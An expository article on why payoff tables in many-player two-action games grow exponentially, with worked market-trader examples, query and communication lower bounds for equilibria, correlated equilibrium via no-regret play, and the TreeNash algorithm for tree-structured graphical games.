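# Payoff tables in many-player two-action games: exponential growth, graphical games and mean-field approximation

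## Payoff tables and why they double with each added player

A two-action game is a one-shot game in which each of n players chooses action 0 or action 1 without seeing the others' choices. Examples include voting for or against a motion and choosing between two roads to work. Textbooks usually describe such a game with a payoff table, which lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. For three players, the table covers eight combinations. For a hundred, it has more entries than any computer could hold, making it impractical for calculating how the players will behave. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) posed the problem in this two-action form in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*: n players need n tables of 2^n entries each, so large games need descriptions that are compact but still general.

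Researchers have mostly shrunk the table in two ways. Graphical games record which players affect each player's payoff and leave the others out of that player's table. Anonymous games and mean-field approximation leave out the other players' identities and keep only the number who choose each action or their average action.

### From three players to four

Suppose three traders each pick one of a town's two markets, North (action 0) or South (action 1). Ana and Cleo both sell bread, and Ben sells cheese. Ana earns 0.2 wherever she goes, 0.5 more if Ben is at the same market, and 0.3 more if Cleo is at the other one. Ben earns 0.1, plus 0.6 if he is with Ana and 0.2 if he is with Cleo. Cleo earns 0.6 if she avoids Ana and 0.3 if she is with Ben. (Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 here and in all that follows.)

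| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Cleo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | North | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| North | North | South | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| North | South | North | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| North | South | South | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| South | North | North | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| South | North | South | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| South | South | North | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
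| South | South | South | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

That makes eight rows and 24 payoffs. The lower half mirrors the upper half only because the two markets are alike. In general, all 24 payoffs can differ.

Now suppose a fourth trader, Dan, arrives to sell olives. Ana's payoff when all three original traders were at North was 0.7. That entry becomes two, one for Dan at North and one for Dan at South, and the two can differ. Every other row splits the same way, so each trader's table grows from 8 entries to 16. Dan also needs his own 16-entry table, so the total rises from 24 entries to 64.

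Each added player splits every row in two, one for each of that player's actions, so a game with n players has 2^n entries per player and n·2^n in all. The last column below assumes eight bytes per number, the usual size for a decimal number on a computer.

| Players | Entries per player | Entries in all | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 192 bytes |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 82 kilobytes |
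| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 21 million | 168 megabytes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 32 billion | 258 gigabytes |
| 100 | about 1.3·10^30 | about 1.3·10^32 | about 10^33 bytes |

The payoff table for a 30-player game is too big for an ordinary laptop's memory, though a large server can hold it. With 40 players, the table takes up about 350 terabytes. Besides storing the payoffs, somebody has to find out what they all are.

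### Payoff differences

A trader deciding where to go doesn't need both of her payoffs in a given situation, only the gap between them. Write x for the actions of everyone except player i, and u_i(a, x) for what i receives when she plays a. The gap is

D_i(x) = u_i(1, x) − u_i(0, x).

If Ben and Cleo are both at North, Ana loses 0.2 by going South instead of North. She loses 0.8 if Ben is at North and Cleo is at South, gains 0.8 if Ben is at South and Cleo is at North, and gains 0.2 if both are at South. Ana's best choice in every case can be read from these four differences. If the town paid her a bonus that depended only on where Ben and Cleo went, her payoffs would change but her best choices would stay the same.

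So 12 differences can replace 24 payoffs for finding stable outcomes, and in general n·2^(n−1) numbers can replace n·2^n. At n = 30 this cuts the count from 32 billion to 16 billion, but a 31st player raises it to 33 billion. The differences show which outcomes are stable but not how well any player does in them, so picking the equilibrium with the highest total payoff still requires the full table.

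### The same growth in computing

Players may randomize. A mixed strategy for player i is a probability p_i of playing action 1, and the players draw their actions independently. The expected payoff to player i from playing a is then a sum over everything the others might do:

U_i(a) = Σ_x u_i(a, x) · Π_{j≠i} q_j(x_j), where q_j(1) = p_j and q_j(0) = 1 − p_j.

The product is the probability that the others play exactly x. Say Ben goes South with probability 0.1 and Cleo with probability 0.2. Ana's expected gain from going South has four terms, one for each of her differences:

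(0.9 × 0.8 × −0.2) + (0.9 × 0.2 × −0.8) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) = −0.22.

To compare a player's two actions, we sum over every combination of the other players' actions, weighting each by its probability. The sum has 2^(n−1) terms, so with 30 players it has about 537 million for each player and 16 billion for all of them. A program can avoid repeating the same multiplications by averaging out one opponent at a time, which halves the list at each step, but it still has to read every entry. A method that gradually improves its estimate of an equilibrium repeats this computation at each iteration.

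### Nash equilibrium, exact and approximate

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is pure if nobody randomizes. In the market game, Ana and Ben at North with Cleo at South is a pure Nash equilibrium because moving alone would cut Ana's payoff from 1.0 to 0.2, Ben's from 0.7 to 0.3 and Cleo's from 0.6 to 0.3. The mirror image, with each trader at the other market, is also a pure equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each trader chooses a market by tossing a fair coin. When two traders do this, the third expects the same payoff at either market and so gains nothing by changing strategy.

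John Nash proved in 1951 that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed. But as Kearns and colleagues point out, Nash's paper contains a three-player game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. No finite sequence of arithmetic operations on the payoffs can produce these probabilities, so most algorithms for many players look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

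If Ben deviates from the first pure equilibrium by playing South one time in ten, his expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is 0.04 less than the 0.7 he could have had. Ana and Cleo are still doing the best they can, so this is a 0.04-Nash equilibrium.

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating, but the strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium. If every player receives δ for action 1 and nothing for action 0, whatever the others do, then everyone playing 0 is a δ-Nash equilibrium, although the only exact equilibrium is everyone playing 1. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which each player could gain δ by deviating and the strategies are at a normalized distance of one from the unique equilibrium.

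A well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is stricter, because every action that a player uses with positive probability must have a payoff within ε of her best action's. Ben sometimes goes to South, which gives him 0.3, when North would give him 0.7. He does this so rarely that he loses only 0.04 on average, but the strategies are well-supported only for ε of 0.4 or more.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses the name "ε-Nash equilibrium" only for this stricter notion, so readers have to check which notion a theorem uses. The paper also shows that, in an n-player game with payoffs of at most 1, an equilibrium in the weaker sense with error ε can be converted in polynomial time into a well-supported one with error √ε·(√ε + 4n − 3). Guaranteeing a well-supported error of 0.1 this way requires an ε of about 0.00012 with three players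 and about 6·10^−8 with a hundred.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices need not be independent. A trusted outsider draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and tells each player only which action she should take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey.

The traders can coordinate using a single public coin. Heads sends Ana and Ben to North and Cleo to South, and tails does the reverse. Both outcomes are pure Nash equilibria, so no trader gains by deviating alone. Average payoffs for Ana, Ben and Cleo are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, compared with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 when each trader tosses a private coin.

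Correlated equilibria can also do more than switch between Nash equilibria. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) use the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each stops or goes. If both stop, each gets 4. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. Recommending each of the three crash-free outcomes with probability 1/3 is a correlated equilibrium with an average total payoff of 6⅔, while no Nash equilibrium gives a total above 6.

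### What PPAD is

NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, suits the search for a Nash equilibrium poorly, because NP-complete problems seem to owe much of their difficulty to the chance that no solution exists, and Nash's theorem rules that out. The class PPAD fits better. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, concerns an enormous directed graph in which every vertex has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. Short programs compute the next and previous vertex from any given one. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. There must be one, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD consists of the search problems that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time, and a problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other PPAD problem can be translated into it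 in the same way. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, to a given accuracy, is PPAD-complete for three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, a question that The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described as unsolved in late November 2026. Researchers therefore rely on conjectures. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* adopts the conjecture that End-of-Line takes time roughly 2^M on an input of length M. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, uses a related conjecture about two-action games with two groups of m players, where each player's payoff depends on at most three other players, all in the other group. It conjectures that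 even getting most players close to a best reply takes time roughly 2^m.

### Polynomial in the table, exponential in n

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A payoff table for n players has length N = n·2^n. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N counts as fast, but it can still be impractical for large n because its running time can grow exponentially with the number of players.

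One way to find the pure Nash equilibria is to check, in each row, whether any player would gain by switching actions. This takes n·2^n comparisons, one for every entry in the table, so the running time is linear in the size of the table. But with 60 players, it would take about 2,200 years at a billion comparisons a second.

Correlated equilibrium has the same trouble. Let P stand for the probability of each row, with N and S for North and South in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo. Ana has no reason to disobey an instruction to go North if

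0.2·P(NNN) + 0.8·P(NNS) − 0.8·P(NSN) − 0.2·P(NSS) ≥ 0.

The coefficients are her payoff differences with the sign reversed. Each player contributes two such inequalities, one per instruction, so the market game has six inequalities in eight unknown probabilities. Linear programming, the standard method for such problems, solves them in time polynomial in the size of the table. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call such problems "easy" for the wrong reason, since the table itself grows exponentially with the number of players. A hundred players contribute only 200 inequalities, but there are about 1.3·10^30 unknowns, too many to list.

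Approximate Nash equilibria seem nearly as easy to find in theory. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, consider drawing k sample actions for each player from an exact equilibrium and replacing the player's probabilities with the observed frequencies. For two actions, if k exceeds 8(ln n − ln ε + ln 16)/ε², the frequencies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with positive probability. So some ε-Nash equilibrium has only probabilities that are multiples of 1/k, and an algorithm can find it by trying all the combinations. For fixed ε the running time is about N^(log log log N), which is almost polynomial because the triple logarithm grows so slowly. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) gives a somewhat slower search, with an exponent of order log((log N)/ε), that returns every ε-Nash equilibrium on its grid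 of probabilities instead of just one.

For n = 30 and ε = 0.1, k is 6,782, and the search covers about 10^115 combinations. The payoff table has N = 32 billion entries, so the number of combinations is roughly the eleventh power of N, a kind of growth that theorists call polynomial.

Users need algorithms that run in time polynomial in n, which is impossible if the algorithm reads the whole table. An algorithm might look up only some of the entries, although lower bounds limit how much this can help. Otherwise the game needs a shorter description. A graphical game lists each player's neighbours and has a small table for each player, while in an anonymous game payoffs depend only on how many others choose action 1. Even with a short description, the expected-payoff sum still has 2^(n−1) terms unless the game's structure allows a quicker way to add them up.

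## How much of the table an algorithm must read

An algorithm might find an equilibrium by reading only a small part of a huge payoff table. Theorists study this possibility with the payoff-query model, in which the algorithm can read the table only through queries. Each query specifies one combination of actions, such as Ana and Ben at North and Cleo at South, and returns every player's payoff for it. The algorithm can use the answers to earlier queries to choose the next one. A randomized algorithm may also make random choices, and it may sometimes give a wrong answer.

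The query complexity of a problem is the number of queries that the best algorithm needs on the worst game. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games that researchers explore through simulation, uses the same measure. Only queries count, so a lower bound holds however fast the computer is. Querying all 2^n combinations is always enough.

### What sampling can do

Suppose we know every player's mixed strategy and want Ana's expected payoff from going South. We can draw an action for each of the others, look up what Ana would get, and repeat. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent draws between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by t or more with probability at most

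2·exp(−2kt²).

To keep the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the number of draws k must be about ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,400. This number doesn't depend on the number of players, so 18,400 draws replace a sum of 537 million terms with 30 players and 6·10^29 terms with 100 players.

Checking whether a set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium takes two such estimates per player, one for each action. We can use each draw for every player by querying the combination drawn and then the n combinations in which one player has switched actions. Getting all 2n estimates within 0.01 simultaneously, with 95% confidence, takes ln(80n)/0.0002 draws of n + 1 queries each. For 100 players, this is about 4.5 million queries, compared with 1.3·10^30 rows in the table. The estimates then give each player's possible gain from deviating to within 0.02.

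Sampling cannot confirm an exact equilibrium. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, consider n/2 separate pairs playing matching pennies, where one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. Changing one payoff in one row can destroy this equilibrium, so a complete check must read essentially the whole table. But such a change moves a player's expected payoff by at most 1/2^(n−1), which makes no practical difference to an approximate equilibrium.

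Evaluating a candidate therefore takes little work, but finding a good one is hard. The grid search from the previous section had about 10^115 candidates for 30 players and ε = 0.1. One candidate requires no search. If everyone tosses a fair coin, a player who switches to her better action gains half the difference between her two payoffs, which is at most 1/2. Uniform mixing is thus a 1/2-Nash equilibrium, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, so any lower bound on queries alone must concern ε below 1/2.

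### Lower bounds for two-action games

Hart and Nisan proved that deterministic algorithms need 2^Ω(n) queries to find even an approximate correlated equilibrium. Here 2^Ω(n) means at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0 once n is large. Every ε-Nash equilibrium is also an ε-correlated equilibrium, so the bound applies to Nash equilibria too.

The argument treats each combination of actions as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ in one player's action. An opponent makes up the payoffs, all 0 or 1, while the algorithm runs. At each queried corner, he arranges that as many players as possible would gain 1 by switching. In a 1/2-correlated equilibrium, a quarter of the players would lose by switching from at least one of the recommended corners. The algorithm could try to force this by querying many of a corner's neighbours first, so the opponent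 settles the payoffs at any corner once more than an eighth of its neighbours are settled. A small set of corners has few edges within it, so this precaution at most doubles the number of settled corners, provided the algorithm makes fewer than 2^(n/8−1) queries.

In their bound, Hart and Nisan count both the queries and the combinations to which the answer gives positive probability. If they counted only queries, the bound would fail at ε = 1/2, because having every player flip a fair coin achieves that ε without any queries. For smaller constant ε, they show that the number of queries alone must grow exponentially.

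The opponent's trick fails against a randomized algorithm because he can't predict its queries. Babichenko (2013) closed part of this gap in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*. He proved that randomized algorithms also need 2^Ω(n) queries to find an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium for some constant ε, even if they only have to succeed with exponentially small probability. But ε is one in 14 million and the exponent is n/22,170, so the guaranteed number of queries reaches a million only at about 440,000 players. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate for a game with 30 players or even a thousand.

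An algorithm would still need exponentially many queries if it could submit any probability distribution over combinations and receive the expected payoffs to within a fixed error. With exact answers, one query could be enough, because suitably chosen probabilities would encode the whole table in the digits of the reply. Babichenko therefore allows each answer an error of δ. An algorithm can simulate each such answer by sampling, with n/δ² ordinary queries, so it needs δ²·2^Ω(n) queries to distributions.

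For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria, Babichenko's bound held only when ε was of order 1/n. The obstacle, as with the conversion formula in the previous section, is that each player may give a bad action a little probability. Removing all of these errors at once can change a player's payoff by up to n times as much as removing one.

Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended the lower bound on queries from well-supported to approximate equilibria by replacing each player with a group that decides by majority. Each group has 8⌈ln(n/ε)⌉ members, which is 80 for 100 players and ε = 0.01. A member's payoff is what the original player would get from the member's own action when every other group plays its majority choice. If one action is worse by more than 4ε, a member can use it at most a quarter of the time without losing more than ε. The chance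 that most of the group uses it is then at most about ε/n, which is so small that removing it from every group at once leaves an 8ε-well-supported equilibrium of the original game. The groups enlarge the game by a logarithmic factor, so the bound weakens slightly, to 2^Ω(n/log n) queries for an ε-Nash equilibrium with constant ε.

*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) removed the logarithm, giving a lower bound of 2^Ω(n) queries. This matches the number needed to read every row, up to the constant in the exponent. The bound holds even if a small fixed share of the players may play arbitrarily badly.

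Unlike most running-time bounds, these bounds don't depend on an unproved conjecture. One such conjecture is the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues cite two 2026 preprints, one from OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, that report refuting it. The reported results don't directly contradict the corresponding conjecture about End-of-Line.

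### Hiding a fixed point in the payoffs

The lower bounds for randomized algorithms use a game whose equilibria give a fixed point of some function f, a point x where f(x) = x. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first loses the squared distance between her number and the second player's, and the second loses the squared distance between his number and f of hers. If f(x) = 1 − x/2 and the first player chooses 0.5, the second prefers 0.75. The first then prefers 0.75 too, which makes the second prefer 0.625. Neither player wants to change only when both choose 2/3, where f(x) = x.

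Randomizing doesn't help them avoid the fixed point. If the second player's number b is random, the first player's expected payoff from choosing a is

−(a − E[b])² − Var(b).

A player can't affect the variance, so she chooses a number near the mean. Babichenko uses two groups of players, each of which chooses the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional cube. To reduce this to two actions, he replaces each number-chooser with a row of players spaced between 0 and 1, each of whom points left or right. The first place where two neighbours point at each other marks the chosen number. When the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every well-supported equilibrium with small enough ε gives an approximate fixed point of f. A payoff query reveals f at only one point, so finding such an equilibrium takes at least as many queries as finding such a fixed point.

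The remaining step is to choose an f whose fixed point is hard to find. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis published a suitable construction in 1989. They draw a long path through the cube from a known starting corner. Near the path, f moves points along it, and far away f moves every point in the same default direction. The only approximate fixed points lie near the path's end. A query far from the path returns only the default direction, so it doesn't reveal where the path goes.

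Following the path from its start takes exponentially many steps. To keep an algorithm from guessing a later point instead, Hart and Nisan make the path a random walk of n·2^(n/3) steps on a cube with 2^n corners. After n² steps, the walk is almost equally likely to be at any corner, so the part already explored gives almost no information about the part far ahead. A guess lands on the remaining path with probability about n·2^(−2n/3). Hart and Nisan used the walk to bound how many table entries an algorithm must read to find an exact correlated equilibrium, and Babichenko adapted it to paths that never cross themselves, as the fixed-point construction requires.

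In the older construction, consecutive corners on the path differ in a single coordinate. Away from the path's end, f may therefore move a point noticeably in only a few of its n coordinates, so only a few players have a clear reason to deviate. Rubinstein replaces the corners with codewords from an error-correcting code, which differ in a constant share of their coordinates. Then f moves a constant share of the coordinates everywhere except near the end, so his bound holds even when some players ignore their payoffs.

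### When each player knows her own table

The query bounds don't cover players who know their own payoffs and can work out a best reply without querying each entry, as real players often can. Communication complexity applies here, because it counts the bits that players must exchange to reach an equilibrium when each starts with only her own table and can compute privately without limit.

Hart and Mansour proved in 2010 that finding a pure or exact mixed Nash equilibrium requires communication exponential in n. The result for exact mixed equilibria is less striking because just writing one down can take exponentially many bits. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, extended the exponential bound to ε-Nash equilibria with constant ε, which do have short descriptions. Two-action games need 2^Ω(n) bits even if the players form two camps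 that share all their tables internally and a share ε of the players may act arbitrarily. The proof again hides a path in a cube, but it splits the directions between the camps. One camp holds long strings of bits and the other holds the positions at which to read them, so neither can follow the path alone.

Checking is still easy here, because once somebody announces a set of strategies, each player can consult her own table and report with a single bit whether she would gain more than ε by deviating.

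The bound also limits how quickly players can learn an equilibrium through repeated play. In an uncoupled process, each player chooses her next action using only her own payoffs and everyone's past actions. Each round of a two-action game transmits n bits, one per player. As Göös and Rubinstein (2018) explain in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, the number of rounds the fastest uncoupled process needs equals the communication complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. So no uncoupled process can reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in every n-player game in fewer than 2^Ω(n) rounds.

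### Why correlated equilibrium is easier

Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium takes far fewer queries. One method is no-regret play, in which an algorithm simulates the players over many rounds. After each round it looks up what each player would have earned from each action, given what the others did, and shifts her probabilities towards the action that would have earned more so far. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned per round by always playing it.

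In a two-action game, Ana's regret for South comes entirely from rounds in which she went North. If somebody drew a past round at random and told each player her action in it, this regret would equal Ana's expected gain from going South whenever she was told to go North. When all the regrets are at most ε, the record of play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. Hart and Nisan report that, with n players, 16·ln(4n)/ε² rounds achieve this with probability at least 1/2, and an algorithm can start again if they don't. For 100 players and ε = 0.1, a run lasts about 9,600 rounds, and the expected number of payoff look-ups, including restarts, is at most 3.8 million, in a table of 1.3·10^32 entries.

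| Equilibrium | Deterministic queries | Randomized queries |
|---|---|---|
| ε-correlated | 2^Ω(n) | O(n log n) |
| Exact correlated | 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n) |
| ε-Nash | 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n) |

In the table, ε is a small constant, and O(n log n) means at most a constant times n log n. The deterministic bound for exact correlated equilibria comes from *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (Babichenko and Barman, 2013). Hart and Nisan's randomized bound for exact equilibria uses payoffs with about n binary digits and again counts the size of the answer. When they wrote, nobody had settled whether the bound also holds for payoffs of 0 and 1.

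No-regret play does not generally produce a Nash equilibrium, which requires independent choices, because the players react to a shared history that links their actions. Suppose the two drivers in the game of chicken reach the correlated equilibrium from the previous section, where each of the three crash-free outcomes occurs in a third of the rounds. Each driver stops two-thirds of the time. If they instead stopped independently with that probability, they would crash one time in nine. Going would then have an average payoff of 3⅓ and stopping an average payoff of 3, so each driver would rather always go.

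Two-player games with a constant total payoff are an exception. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) shows that if both regrets are at most ε, the players' separate average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the payoffs from the linked play cancel when we add the two regret conditions. With other payoffs they need not cancel. With three or more players, even the value of always going South depends on how often the others played particular combinations of actions, which we can't determine from their separate averages.

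### Structure as the source of savings

Randomized algorithms can find approximate correlated equilibria with few queries, but in some games they need many queries to find approximate Nash equilibria. An algorithm that always finds a Nash equilibrium with few queries must exploit some regularity in the payoffs. If each of 100 players is affected by three known others, each has only 16 distinct payoffs, and 1,600 queries read them all. If payoffs depend only on a player's own action and how many others choose action 1, each player has 200 distinct payoffs, and at most 20,000 queries suffice. Limiting each player's influence on the others can also help. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) gives a lower bound for approximate pure equilibria that weakens as this influence shrinks.

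Goldberg and Roth proved more generally that, for any class of games with short descriptions, the number of queries needed to find an approximate well-supported equilibrium is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and the length of the description. Their algorithm still takes exponential time to choose its queries and compute an equilibrium from the answers. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding such equilibria is PPAD-hard for concisely described games in general, and later work extends this to graphical games. A short description reduces the number of payoffs an algorithm must read, but a fast algorithm also needs structure that simplifies the search for an equilibrium.

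## Graphical games and the algorithm for trees

In many large games, only a few of the other players affect any one player's payoff. A salesperson competes mainly with colleagues in neighbouring regions, and an employee deals mostly with a manager and a few subordinates. Kearns and colleagues introduced graphical games to describe such situations. Each player is a point in a graph, and a line joins two players, called neighbours, if either one's action affects the other's payoff. Each player's payoff table has one entry for every combination of her own action and her neighbours' actions.

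A player with d neighbours therefore has a payoff table with 2^(d+1) entries. If d is the largest number of neighbours any player has, called the degree of the graph, then n players need at most n·2^(d+1) entries in all. With 30 players and a degree of 3, that is 480 entries instead of 32 billion.

In the market game, suppose Dan's choice of market affects only Cleo's payoff and his own, and his payoff depends only on where he and Cleo go. Ana's and Ben's tables stay at 8 entries each, Cleo's doubles to 16, and Dan's has 4, so the game has 36 entries instead of 64. In general, a new player adds one table and doubles only her neighbours' tables.

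The expected-payoff sum also shrinks, because averaging over the actions of d neighbours takes 2^d terms. In the 30-player game with degree 3, each sum has at most 8 terms instead of 537 million.

This representation is exact as long as a player's payoff never changes when a non-neighbour switches actions. Leaving out a weak but real influence produces a different game, whose equilibria may only be approximate equilibria of the original. Any game is a graphical game if we draw a line between every two players, but then each table has 2^n entries again. In the original market game, Ana, Ben and Cleo all affect one another, so the graph is a triangle and all 24 payoffs are needed.

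### How TreeNash works

Kearns and colleagues developed TreeNash, an algorithm that finds equilibria when the graph is a tree. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, such as a company's chart of who reports to whom. Removing a player splits a tree into separate branches, so once we fix that player's mixed strategy, the choices of players in one branch don't affect payoffs in another.

The algorithm picks any player as the root and works towards her from the leaves, the players with only one neighbour. For each player V other than the root, it passes a table T(w, v) to W, V's neighbour on the side of the root. The table has an entry for every pair of probabilities w and v that W and V might use. The entry is 1 if, with W held at w, the players in V's branch have an equilibrium among themselves in which V plays v, and 0 otherwise.

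1. If V is a leaf, T(w, v) is 1 whenever v is a best reply to w.
2. If V has other neighbours U_1, …, U_k farther from the root, they have already sent her their tables. T(w, v) is 1 if there are probabilities u_1, …, u_k such that every T(v, u_i) is 1 and v is a best reply to w and the u_i together. The algorithm stores these probabilities, which it calls a witness.
3. The root has no W, so her table lists only her own probabilities. Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one of them has a 1.
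4. The algorithm then works back from the root. It picks a root probability marked 1 and a witness for it, which tells the root's neighbours what to play. Each of them looks up a witness for her own probability and the root's, and so on out to the leaves.

Step 2 does not have to check that the branches behind U_1 and U_2 are consistent with each other, because they meet only at V. Different choices in step 4 lead to different equilibria, and the algorithm can produce every equilibrium of the game this way.

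### A path of three players

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, with player 2 in the middle. Player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2's action and 0 otherwise. Player 3 gets 1 for differing from player 2 and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1/2 for matching player 3, plus 1/2 for differing from player 1.

Each player's expected gain from playing action 1 instead of action 0 is then:

- player 1: 2p_2 − 1
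- player 2: p_3 − p_1
- player 3: 1 − 2p_2

A player with a positive gain must play action 1, a player with a negative gain must play action 0, and a player with a gain of zero may mix in any proportion.

Let player 3 be the root. Player 1 is a leaf, so the table she passes to player 2 marks her best replies to p_2, which are p_1 = 0 when p_2 is below 1/2, p_1 = 1 when p_2 is above 1/2, and every p_1 when p_2 is 1/2.

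Player 2 now works out which pairs (p_3, p_2) to mark. For p_2 = 0.3, player 1's table allows only p_1 = 0. Player 2 is willing to mix only if p_3 = p_1, so p_3 must be 0 as well. The other cases work in the same way:

| p_2 | p_1 allowed by player 1's table | p_3 that makes p_2 a best reply |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | anything | the same as p_1 |
| above 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Player 3 wants to differ from player 2. If p_2 is below 1/2, she would play action 1, but the table allows only p_3 = 0. If p_2 is above 1/2, she would play action 0, but the table allows only p_3 = 1. That leaves p_2 = 1/2, where she is indifferent between the two actions, so every p_3 gets a 1 in the root's table, with p_2 = 1/2 as its witness.

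On the way back, suppose the algorithm picks p_3 = 0.3. Player 2 must then play 1/2, and the witness for that pair is p_1 = 0.3. The equilibria are all the profiles with p_2 = 1/2 and p_1 = p_3. There are infinitely many, and none is pure.

Players 1 and 3 don't affect each other's payoffs, yet in equilibrium they must use the same probability. In the textbook chapter *Graphical Games*, Kearns (2007) describes this kind of indirect influence as one of the computational challenges of graphical games. Because of this influence, an algorithm can't solve each neighbourhood separately.

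### Rounding the probabilities to a grid

The tables in TreeNash have an entry for every pair of real numbers between 0 and 1, so a computer can't list all the entries. The approximate version considers only probabilities that are multiples of a step τ, where 1/τ is a whole number. It also accepts any reply whose payoff is within ε of the best. Any set of strategies it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium, because it has checked every player's reply. But τ must be small enough for at least one set of strategies to pass this check.

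To find such a step, we start from an exact equilibrium and round each probability to the nearest grid point, which moves it by at most τ/2. A player's expected gain from playing action 1 instead of action 0 is linear in each neighbour's probability and lies between −1 and 1. Moving one neighbour's probability by τ/2 therefore changes this gain by at most τ, and moving all d of them changes it by at most dτ.

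A player who was mixing was indifferent between her two actions before the rounding, so their payoffs now differ by at most dτ. A player who wasn't mixing had a probability of 0 or 1, which are both grid points, so the rounding didn't change her strategy, and her other action is now better by at most dτ. No player can therefore gain more than dτ by deviating, so a step of ε/d is small enough. Kearns states the same bound in the 2007 chapter.

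The bound can be tight. On the three-player path, a grid with 21 steps has no point at 1/2, so the exact equilibrium (1, 1/2, 1) might round to (1, 10/21, 1). Player 1 then matches player 2 with probability 10/21. Switching would raise that probability to 11/21, a gain of 1/21, which equals dτ for a player with one neighbour.

The original 2001 bound was much looser. Kearns and colleagues showed that rounding produces an equilibrium with error at most

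2^(k+2) · k · log₂k · τ,

where k = d + 1 counts the player herself. Their proof treats the expected payoff as a sum over the 2^k rows of the player's table, each weighted by a product of k probabilities. Rounding changes each product by at most 2k·log₂k·τ, and the proof adds up these changes as if every row could change by the maximum. But the row probabilities always sum to 1, so for large k they can't all change by anything like that much.

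For a neighbourhood of three, including the player herself, and ε = 0.1, the 2001 bound requires about 1,500 grid steps, while the bound of dτ requires 20. When Kearns and colleagues plotted the tables for an example tree with eight players, they used a step of 0.01, or 100 grid steps, with ε = 0.05, although their theorem requires at least 3,000 steps at that ε. Under the newer bound, 100 steps are enough if no player has more than five neighbours.

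*On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* traces the improvement to an unpublished note from December 2002, which showed that the number of steps need only grow in proportion to k/ε. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou rediscovered the result about five years later with a more complicated proof.

### Is the running time polynomial?

Kearns and colleagues state that the grid version runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 2^k, and therefore in the size of the game's description. The claim is true if the degree is fixed, but their step count doesn't support it when the degree can grow.

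To fill in one player's table, the algorithm tries every combination of grid probabilities for her and her neighbours. Kearns and colleagues estimate that this takes about (1/τ)^(2k) steps, where k is now the number of neighbours farther from the root. Under their bound, 1/τ grows at least as fast as 2^k, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as (2^k)^(2k). This is not polynomial in 2^k, because the exponent 2k grows with k.

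The coarser grid greatly reduces the work but doesn't remove the problem. In the table below, ε = 0.1 and the last column uses the coarser grid.

| Neighbours | Payoffs per player | Grid steps, 2001 bound | Grid steps, newer bound | Combinations per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | about 1,500 | 20 | 9,261 |
| 3 | 16 | 5,120 | 30 | about 920,000 |
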